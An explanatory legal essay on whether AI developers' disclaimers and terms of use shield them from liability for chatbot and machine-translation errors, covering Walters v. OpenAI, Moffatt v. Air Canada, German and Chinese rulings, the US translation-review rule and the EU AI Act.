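Canada's government made its institutions responsible for having high-impact translations checked. Most private developers make the user responsible for this in their terms of use. Whether those terms legally protect the developer depends on who suffers the loss, what that person knew and what kind of claim they bring.

### What terms of use can and cannot do

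Terms of use can form a contract in which the user accepts the developer's conditions in return for the service. The user must have had fair notice of the conditions and done something that counts as agreeing to them. Courts are more likely to treat ticking a box or clicking a button as agreement than mere use of a website. Hardly anyone reads the terms, but they can usually still be binding.

A contract can also limit what the developer owes. If a court upholds OpenAI's cap of $100 or a year's fees, a user who loses $5,000 because of a wrong answer may win the case but recover very little. Many countries restrict such clauses. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops a business from using its consumer terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

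Even when nobody is suing over the contract, the developer can also use the terms as evidence that the user knew about possible errors and so had less reason to believe the output.

But a contract normally binds only those who make it. A person falsely accused of a crime in a chatbot's output has not agreed to the developer's terms, so the developer cannot hold that person to its liability cap. Some terms require business users to reimburse the developer if somebody else sues. This can move the cost from the developer to the user's employer, but it doesn't weaken the injured person's claim.

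Fine print usually does not excuse a misleading overall impression. American regulators judge an advertisement by its overall effect on a reasonable consumer, so an accurate sentence in the terms does not make up for a false headline. Microsoft might struggle to use its "entertainment purposes" clause against someone who lost money while shopping through Copilot, because Microsoft itself offers the shopping feature.

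### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who had been warned

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The court let the case proceed in January 2024 without giving reasons, but in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

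Walters had not been part of the conversation, so OpenAI could not use its terms against him as a contract. It used them instead as evidence of what Riehl would have believed, which mattered because a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman quotes the judge's conclusion that a reasonable user in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it.

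Riehl had much better reasons for doubt than a general warning. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, which gave him reason to doubt that specific output. He also sat on the foundation's board, and he found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The ruling therefore doesn't show that a one-line disclaimer under a chat window would have been enough.

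The warnings helped OpenAI again when the judge considered fault. As a public figure, Walters had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The judge found that OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about those that remained. Walters also argued that it was negligent to release a system known to make things up. The judge replied that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss, which the judge treated as a separate reason to reject the claim.

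AEI welcomes the result because it gives developers a reason to be open about their products' problems. However, it may encourage them to write more warnings rather than better ones. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, but points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are always enough, this kind of lawsuit has no future.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will always protect developers from liability. As AI becomes more accurate and people use it for more of their work, it gets harder to argue that a reasonable user would not believe its output. In the experiments on general warnings, many participants kept relying on an AI system after being warned, which supports this doubt.

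Another American case may test the point. In July 2026 Google failed to get Robby Starbuck's defamation suit dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck has not won yet, and Walters also got past this stage before losing.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a customer who believed the answer

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after the journey. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page that explained this.

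Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

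Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what a chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to another page of the site did not excuse the airline, because it gave no reason for expecting customers to check the chatbot's answer against that page. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

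Air Canada tried to rely on conditions in its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never gave Rivers a copy, so he found the defence unproven. He did not decide that disclaimers don't work, though commentators sometimes cite the case as proof of that. The decision also mentions no warning that the chatbot could be wrong. A clear warning might have made Moffatt's reliance less reasonable, but an airline that provides a chatbot to answer customers' questions can't easily argue that they shouldn't have believed the answers.

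The decision is compatible with the one in Georgia because the facts differed. Moffatt lost money because he believed a company's statement about its own policy, which the company could easily have checked. In the Georgia case, nobody lost anything, and Riehl doubted the statement, which was about a lawsuit that didn't involve the company.

### Germany and China

A judgment from LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, gives much less weight to what users know about AI. When people searched Google for a publishing house, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". Its AI overview, a summary above the search results, then described the publisher as known for dishonest practices and connected it with unrelated businesses. None of the linked pages made that connection.

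Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a false statement does not become lawful just because readers could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, since many people read the headline and never open the paper. The overview made sense by itself and did not hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and open every link.

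Google had labelled the text as an AI overview and put further information behind a three-dot menu. Neither prevented the ruling against it, but the judgment leaves open whether a prominent warning inside the text would have changed the outcome. The consequences were also milder than an award of damages. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop infringing another's rights without finding fault. Google must not repeat most of the statements and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It has challenged the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

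German courts do not all agree. Four days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries, partly because users understand that the information comes from other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm analysis, finds this view more realistic. But the Berlin claims concerned a different area of law, and a reader who knows that a summary draws on other websites may still believe it.

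In China, a user sued over a chatbot that gave wrong information about a university campus. The chatbot maintained that the information was correct and promised 100,000 yuan if it was not. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the lawyer Ivy Liang reports that neither side appealed. The court treated the output as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove both fault and harm. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, the court found no harm and held that nobody had authorised the chatbot to make binding promises. It also counted the developer's warnings, in the app and the user agreement, as part of reasonable care. Under this approach, a warning is one of several precautions, and a developer that had taken no others might have lost.

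### A duty to have translations reviewed

American health-care providers cannot meet their legal duties by warning patients that software translated a text. A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.201, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions will nearly always need this review. Providers must also offer a qualified interpreter for conversations when the patient needs one. The rule applies to virtually every organisation in the health-care system, according to the National Health Law Program (2025).

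The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule has been in effect since July 2024. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* reports that when HHS proposed the rule, it wrote that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for real use. That assessment is now several years old, but the duty to review, like Canada's rule for high-impact texts, depends on the text, not on the software's accuracy.

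The official text still included the review requirement on 20 July 2026, as eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* shows. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender identity provisions in the same set of rules, and HHS has stopped enforcing them, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. On 23 July, HHS (2026) announced that it would no longer treat a policy as discriminatory under a separate civil rights regulation merely because the policy has worse effects on one group. The duty to review translations remains in place, but the announcement may close another route for complaints about language barriers.

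It is harder to tell how well the rule works in practice. The section on translation does not require hospitals to report how many texts a translator has reviewed, so a breach may go unnoticed unless a patient complains, and few patients will know the rule exists.

### Instructions for use under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more than a general warning for "high-risk" systems, including many that public authorities use to make decisions about people. Under Article 13, the provider must supply clear instructions that state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. An organisation that uses the system must follow these instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. Under Article 9, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and control those that remain,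 with information as a supplement to safer design.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports both dates.

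Even then, most translation tools will probably fall outside them. The Act exempts systems that only prepare material for a later human assessment, and its introductory text gives the translation of initial documents as an example. The drafters evidently expected such translations to have little influence on the decision, which may be right for a routine form but not for a witness's letter in an asylum case.

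The Act also exempts systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. A developer cannot count on this exemption just by calling a public demo a research prototype, since people may use the demo for their own letters and decisions. Another exemption covers research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

The AI Act does not give an injured person compensation. The Munich judges noted that it lets people complain to a regulator and leaves other legal remedies in place. One such remedy is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability for injuries. Under its introductory text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product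 safe. An injured person would still have to prove the defect, and it is uncertain whether a court would consider one wrong translation enough.

### Should warned adults answer for their choices?

The strongest argument for making users responsible is that they know what a translation is for. The same app can translate a menu and a medicine label, and its developer often cannot tell which translations matter. A free tool that is right nine times out of ten can be very useful to an adult who understands the odds. If developers had to pay for every error, they might withdraw the languages in which errors are most common, and speakers of those languages often have the fewest alternatives. The judges in Georgia and Hangzhou worried about rules that would make developers pay even if they had been careful.

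This argument is persuasive when the user understood the warning, had another option and bears the loss. Suppose a nurse accepts a translation app's terms on a personal phone. Months later, she uses the app to translate "take one tablet every 12 hours". The app mistranslates "one" as "two", and the patient takes a double dose.

The patient never saw the warning and did not choose the app, so even someone who believes firmly in personal responsibility has no reason to make the patient bear the consequences. At most, the argument supports holding the nurse responsible, or the hospital that employs her. Blaming the nurse is rather harsh if no interpreter was available and her employer had never told her what to do.

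A notice that translations "may contain errors" gives the nurse no way to find the wrong number in a language she can't read, which weakens the developer's argument that warning her was enough. American courts accept a similar argument from drug manufacturers, who can usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. But a drug manufacturer tells the doctor which patients are at risk and what to watch for, and the doctor has the training to use this information. The developer would have a better case if it had plainly told the nurse not to use the app for medical instructions, since she could have followed that advice.

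### Should the party who can best prevent errors pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. The Munich judges reasoned similarly, noting that only Google could influence its algorithms and that it could compare its overviews with the source pages. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) wants American courts to hold the companies accountable.

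An invented example shows how this would work for the patient. Suppose hospitals hand out ten million machine-translated instruction sheets a year. One in 100 contains a dangerous error, and each error causes $5,000 of harm on average, so the expected harm is $50 per sheet. A translator who checks the sheets catches 90% of the errors. The translator charges $20 per sheet to a hospital with a regular contract, but $60 to a patient. The developer could halve the error rate for $10 million a year, or $1 per sheet.

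| Who acts | Cost per sheet | Harm avoided per sheet | Net gain per sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient hires a translator | $60 | $45 | −$15 |
| Developer improves the software | $1 | $25 | $24 |
| Hospital pays for review | $20 | $45 | $25 |
| Developer and hospital both act | $21 | $47.50 | $26.50 |

Leaving the patient to bear the loss is the worst choice, because the patient has no affordable way to prevent the error, and the developer and the hospital then have less reason to try. The hospital is best able to prevent errors in this text. It knows that a mistake in a dose is dangerous, and it can pay for a review or print a standard instruction that a translator has already checked. The American rule follows this logic by placing the duty on the health-care provider.

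If hospitals review every sheet, the developer's improvement adds only $1.50. But staff often use translation apps without any review, and then better software is the patient's only protection. Making hospitals pay for everything would give the developer too little reason to improve the software.

In practice, it is hard to tell who could have prevented an error most cheaply. These costs are invented, and a court would have to estimate the real ones after the accident, when every precaution looks obvious. A small clinic may also pay far more for a review than a large hospital does. If the translation existed only on the nurse's phone, the patient may be unable to prove what the app produced.

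A hospital that buys a translation system can settle some questions of responsibility in advance. It can ask for tested error rates in the languages its patients speak, keep a record of each translation, and negotiate who pays if one goes wrong. A nurse who accepts a free app's standard terms can't negotiate any of this, and the patient isn't asked to agree to those terms.
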